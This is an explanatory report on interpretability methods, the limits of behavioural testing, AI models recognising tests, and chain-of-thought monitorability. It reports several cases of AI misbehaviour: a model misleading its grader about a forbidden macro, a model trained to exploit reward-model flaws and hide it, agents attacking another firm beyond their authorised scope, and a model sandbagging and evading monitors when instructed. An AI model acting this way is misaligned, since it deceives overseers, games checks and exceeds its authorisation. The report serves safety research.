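Chanin and colleagues then tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released. The task was to identify the first letter of a word from the activations. One feature looked like a detector for "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. It didn't activate on "short", although the model could spell the word, but a feature for "short" did. Per unit of activation, the "short" feature contributed only about a fifth as much of the S direction as the main feature, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount. Switching it off sharply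 reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect when they first removed the feature's S component.

"A is for Absorption" reports that features in sparse autoencoders often fail to activate on inputs they appear to cover, because a more specific feature activates instead. It found this problem, called absorption, in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and larger or sparser autoencoders had more of it. None of Google DeepMind's autoencoders identified words' first letters as well as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples. Missing a first letter is trivial, but the same failure in a feature for deception would matter a great deal, because a developer could take the inactive feature as evidence that the model was not being deceptive.

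Later work has confirmed that absorption occurs but has not eliminated it. Barez and colleagues still list it as a systematic failure, and add that retraining a dictionary with a different random seed can change it substantially. Often fewer than half the features reappear, although common and clear ones are more stable. They describe one promising fix, which trains the model and autoencoder together so that the arrows overlap less. But this changes the model, so it can't be used to explain a model that a developer has already trained and wants to leave unchanged.

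Dictionaries also fail to reproduce part of the activation, as those for Claude 3 Sonnet did. The size of the missing part is a poor guide to its importance, since the Jacobian lens results suggest that a small share of the variance can account for much of a model's reasoning. Running the model on the reconstructions is a more direct test. Barez and colleagues report such a test on an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, the networks that Anthropic used to trace circuits. When the transcoders replaced every MLP, the model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

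Circuit graphs avoid this mismatch only because they include unexplained error terms and hold attention weights fixed. The problem extends beyond dictionaries. Barez and colleagues write that circuits in general typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

### From explanation to use

ROME, an editing method published in 2022, was based on the idea that knowing where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. It used a form of activation patching to locate facts such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, then changed the weights of an MLP layer so that the model gave a different answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that such edits also worked in layers where the fact was supposedly not stored. They argued that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen layer was necessary or the best one to edit.

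Makelov and colleagues offered an explanation based on GPT-2 XL, where they found that a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction, which can use a dormant pathway like the one in the three-neuron network. The intervention almost completely failed after they removed the part of the direction that the next matrix ignores. If this explanation is right, ROME can create a new route to the desired answer in many layers, regardless of where the original fact is stored. This strengthens the case against treating a successful edit as proof of where a fact is stored, though the edit may still be useful.

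Similarly, finding a feature does not mean researchers can steer a model with it predictably. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), whose study the 2025 report cited, adjusted features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate changes could shift the model's answers without much damage to its abilities, and one feature reduced several kinds of bias. But some features also affected biases that seemed unrelated to their labels, and large changes made the model worse in general. A label based on what activates a feature therefore did not reliably predict the effect of amplifying it. These results were mixed, and they are weaker evidence that steering is useless than the 2025 report's wording suggests.

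Comparisons with simple probes weakened the case for sparse autoencoders. In early 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested them in conditions where they might be expected to help, such as scarce or mislabelled training data, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary classifiers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that a linear probe on the raw activations detected harmful requests better than probes built on autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data. The team then made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

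Autoencoders may still be useful despite these comparisons, because they can suggest concepts that nobody thought to test. To train a probe, a developer has to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend autoencoders for exploration, and suggest that supervised methods may be more reliable once the concept is known.

### How to test an explanation

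Many of these disputes lasted because researchers used different measures and left out obvious comparisons. Barez and colleagues propose judging every method on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What researchers should check |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance assigned to each component matches the effect of changing it |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour or activation the explanation covers |
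| Stability | Whether the finding survives new random seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether people predict the model better with the explanation than without it |

For causal validity, suppose M is the model's average score on some behaviour. Researchers replace the activations of the proposed components with reference values and measure M again, then do the same for everything except those components:

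necessity = 1 − M(components replaced) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(everything else replaced) / M(full model)

Both measures should be close to 1. Researchers should also repeat the test with random sets of components of the same size, because removing enough of a network damages almost any behaviour. The 200-neuron circuit of Arora and colleagues scored well on a closely related pair of measures, but only for one grammatical choice.

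The framework also calls for baselines such as random directions, single neurons and supervised probes. Using the framework would reveal several of the problems above, although Barez and colleagues acknowledge that running the full set of tests takes substantial resources and that the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary. An explanation that people find convincing can still fail the causal tests, so the framework scores convincingness and causal test performance separately.

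Researchers also disagree about how much an explanation has to achieve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Supporters of what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability want a complete account of the mechanism. They see absorption and unexplained activations as serious failures, because the missing part might be the dangerous one. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability start from a specific safety task and ask whether a tool does it better than the alternatives. They can accept an incomplete explanation if it helps with the task, but they have to give up even an elegant one if a probe does the task better.

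The pragmatic standard is easier to apply and has already changed what some researchers work on, but a fair comparison needs cases where someone knows the right answer. Researchers can build these for harmful requests, but building them for a form of deception that nobody has seen is much harder. The ambitious approach is meant to cover such cases, but Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the field still had "considerable distance to cover" before meeting most of its goals.

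By mid-2026, some leading developers were using interpretability to supplement their alignment tests and to monitor running models. It was still unclear how widely useful the new techniques were, or whether they could match simpler methods, including ones that don't examine the model's internals.

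## Whether a model can be judged safe without understanding its internals

Companies already release models that nobody can fully explain, so they need other grounds for thinking a model is safe enough. Many developers rely on thorough testing, several layers of safeguards, and monitoring after release. Doctors have similarly long used lithium and general anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work, because trials showed their effects on patients. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) also draws a comparison with medicine when it calls for cautious, graduated releases to measure models' effects on mental health.

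Other researchers think this is not enough for a system with open-ended uses, especially one that may recognise a test. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that risks fall below set limits, using evidence from a model's outputs, its internals and its training. The paper describes two hypothetical models that behave identically across a set of situations. One follows its developer's instructions, while the other follows them only until it infers that the evaluator isn't paying attention. An evaluator could not tell the two models apart from their outputs in those situations, and would need other evidence.

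### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run that long would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
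|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

This doesn't predict 300,000 failures. The true rate could be zero, but 10,000 clean tests can't rule out a rate that high.

Such a bound may be good enough for minor errors, but it is far too weak for catastrophes. Wasil and colleagues give, as one illustrative limit, a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI systems escape human control. If a single failure could cause this, and people used the model a billion times, the failure rate per use would have to be below 1 in 100 trillion. Showing that by random testing alone would take about 300 trillion tests without a failure.

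Nobody proposes to do it that way. Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, search where failures are most likely, so they find many that random testing would miss. But their results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Developers also add safeguards that work when the model fails. If a monitor catches 99 of every 100 failures, 3,000 of the 300,000 in the table would get through. A second monitor that caught 99 of every 100 of those would leave 30.

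The second step works only if the two monitors miss different things, and a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other. In a November 2025 update to the first safety report, Bengio described layered safeguards as much stronger than any single one, but reported that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get through about half the time.

OpenAI's safety case for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was mainly behavioural. One test was based on a July incident in which the company's agents had attacked another firm's systems. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour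 as Sol. Both results are good evidence of improvement over Sol, but neither puts a useful limit on the rate of rare failures. Even if Astra had received no flags in 54,000 tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 55,000 in a billion. Six days after the release, OpenAI added the caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

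### Models that recognise tests

The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Language models, unlike drugs in a trial, can increasingly detect that they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues listed this in February 2026 as a reason reliable testing before release had become harder.

Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into prose, to look for suspicions that models don't write down. In one of its safety tests, a model reads in a fictional company's emails that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the translated activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

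To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and had a grader read the translations. They counted a response as test-aware if at least one translation referred to an evaluation. On ten of the 16 sets of tests they examined, more than 5 per cent of responses counted as test-aware, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic reported a rate of 16 per cent on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software problems. In real conversations on claude.ai, the rate was below 1 per cent.

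Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect its suspicion and measured the rate again. Adding a vector associated with being in a test raised the rate on all six sets of tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to sound more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven sets, although some of the differences were within noise. The measure therefore tracks something real, but the 50-token rule is arbitrary, and on the blackmail test the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed. For these reasons, the researchers use the rates to compare tests and don't treat 26 per cent as the true share.

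How much damage this does to the testing arithmetic depends on what the model does with its suspicion. Take the worst case, in which it never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a share a of tests and a share b of real uses, then

real failure rate = measured failure rate × (1 − b) / (1 − a)

If a is 26 per cent and b is 1 per cent, the real rate is only about a third higher than the measured one, and the bound from 10,000 tests rises from 3 to 4 in 10,000. But if the model recognises 99.9 per cent of tests, the real rate could be 990 times the measured one, and the same clean record would be consistent with failures in almost 30 per cent of uses. The recognition rate on tests that offer an opportunity for serious harm therefore matters more than the average across a benchmark, and those tests may be the easiest to recognise.

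A toy experiment shows that a cue about grading can change a model's behaviour, although recognising a test doesn't always do so. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number when a user asked for one. When its background instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number instead, and it never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited a text translation of one activation so that "reward" became "penalty", converted the edit back into activations, and added it to the model. Odd answers became much more common, though the result was brittle. Comparing answers with and without the code would have revealed the change in behaviour without any internal evidence, but that evidence helped to explain it.

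### What internal evidence contributes to a release

Anthropic included one finding from these translations in the system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model. Although the instructions for a training task forbade macros, Mythos used one and set a variable to indicate that it hadn't. The translations described the variable as a way to mislead the task's grader, but the model's written output did not.

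Evidence from a model's internals is useful for finding the specific cause of a strange result. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Translations of its internal activity suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, rather than planning to deceive. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, not in the tokens leading up to it. A circuit graph, made with a different method, supported this account.

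An audit that finds no problems is much weaker evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested auditing agents on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes. The auditors had to discover the reason for such behaviour without access to the training data. They succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the translations, and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools.

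That is a real gain, but the better-equipped auditors still missed the motive in at least 85 per cent of runs. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a hidden motive like this one. If an audit would find it 15 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8.6 per cent. Repeating the audit would help if the runs succeeded or failed independently, but runs that read the same layer may fail for the same reason. Translations from a later layer often mentioned particular flaws but did not reveal the overall motive. When auditors could search the documents that had planted the motive, a simple text search worked well and the translations added nothing.

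Google has used a simpler kind of internal evidence in a product. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe takes very little compute to run because the model computes the activations anyway.

Attacks were hard to detect in long prompts. A basic probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a 100-token attack hidden in 900,000 tokens of harmless code barely changes the result, and the probe missed 99 per cent of such attacks. Kramár and colleagues instead selected a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which read and judged each prompt.

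| What they measured | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate short security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks missed when they build up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks missed when another model disguises them in a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

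The probe's overall weighted error was slightly higher than Flash's, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe first and sending only the uncertain 8 per cent of requests to Flash did better than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. This work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. But a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent would produce seven million false alarms per billion ordinary requests, and the researchers accept that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

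The probes also leave the wider argument about understanding unsettled. They use a model's internals without explaining them, and they check the user's request for harmful intentions. A developer can cite them as evidence that fewer dangerous requests will get through, but not as evidence about whether the model has a hidden motive.

### Chain of thought

The chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer, seems easier to examine than a model's internals, since anyone can read it. Models use it because they can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token. Writing down an intermediate result lets a model read it back and continue from there. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working for a hard maths problem.

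The best argument for monitoring a model's chain of thought is that, when a task is too hard to do without it, the text has to carry some of the information that leads to the answer. But the text is output, and the information it carries may not match its apparent meaning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways the text can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

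| How the text can mislead | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes plausible reasons for it | Add a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions the hint |
| The model needs the extra steps, but the words don't describe what it computes in them | Alter the text, and check whether performance falls as expected |
| The choice or order of words carries hidden information | Paraphrase the text, and check whether performance drops |

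Even a faithful text helps only if people can read it, a monitor can spot harmful behaviour in it, and the monitor does better with it than with the model's actions alone. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of the relevant measurements, but that none had published all of them.

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported a more basic problem with Astra's design, which was that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, identified the reported technique as "recurrent depth", in which activations pass through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Running 60 layers four times, for example, allows 240 steps in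 a row without any text. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist told Fortune that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that he had also co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report on this.

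As of October, OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the design. But the concern also rests on OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and Astra could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote. In one evaluation, telling it about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to a passage of the system card that Gizmodo quoted. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

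OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests that told the model to evade, that it found no sign of hidden codes in the text, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But Astra's better score is harder to trust because the reasoning behind it is less visible. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote the same week that alignment audits were "starting to get really hard" and would need new methods, such as ones based on interpretability. A model with recurrent depth still produces activations at every step, which interpretability methods could in principle read, but researchers would first have to show that tools built for ordinary designs work on this design.

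### Outside evaluators and liability

Most of the evidence above comes from the companies that built the models. Outsiders who want to check it need more than ordinary chatbot access. Some developers have shared internal models and their raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit evaluator, for a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind says it may grant access to raw reasoning where an assurance task justifies it. Anthropic would generally seek to share details of a model's architecture when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that the details could leak. Davies and Bearman want both kinds of access to become standard for qualified evaluators, which would let outsiders check whether a model still needs to write its reasoning down. To repeat an activation-based audit, outsiders would also need access to the activations.

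Regulation does little to make developers explain how their models work internally. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign it to evaluate their most capable models and report to the EU's AI Office. It gives them considerable freedom in choosing methods and doesn't require them to explain a model's internals before releasing it.

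Opacity also makes it harder to establish who is liable when a model causes harm. If a car's brakes fail, an engineer can examine them to determine whether the design, manufacturing or maintenance was at fault. Someone harmed by an AI model can often show what it did, but not why. The cause might be the original training data, another company's later changes, or an unusual prompt, and a different party could be liable in each case. Researchers traced Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language to its training data. A court would want a similar account of the harm, but a claimant couldn't produce one without the developer's model and data.

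A model's written reasoning can partly make up for developers' limited understanding of its internals. After OpenAI's agents attacked systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July, investigators found that one agent had written that the exploit was outside its intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Records like this could matter a great deal in a lawsuit, and they will become less useful if models write down less of their reasoning.

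The law can also shift the burden of proof. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm. It can do so if the claimant has shown that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The presumption helps the claimant but doesn't explain how the model works. Where no such rule applies, developers have an incentive not to look inside their models, because a company that finds a warning sign and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself.

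### What would change each side's mind

The most useful experiment for supporters of behavioural testing would suppress a model's recognition of tests and measure whether it then behaves worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have shown that researchers can lower the measured recognition. If serious misbehaviour then rose sharply, clean test records would lose much of their value, and the case for requiring internal evidence would be strong. If it stayed flat across many models and many kinds of harm, evaluation awareness would look more like a minor problem for behavioural testing than a fatal one. The case for requiring internal evidence would be stronger still if a model passed its tests and then failed in public in a way that its activations had predicted.

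The most important test for those who demand internal evidence is a blind trial that Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024. Testers would prepare, say, 100 models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, an unknown number of them deceptive, and developers would have to identify the deceptive ones from their internals. If developers repeatedly failed, it would mean that regulators were asking for evidence nobody could supply. Success would be much more convincing if it held for kinds of deception that the tools' designers had never seen. The demand for internal evidence would also weaken if pre-release tests correctly predicted, over a long period, how often models failed in use, at least for failures common enough to count. Such a record would provide little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that has not yet happened.
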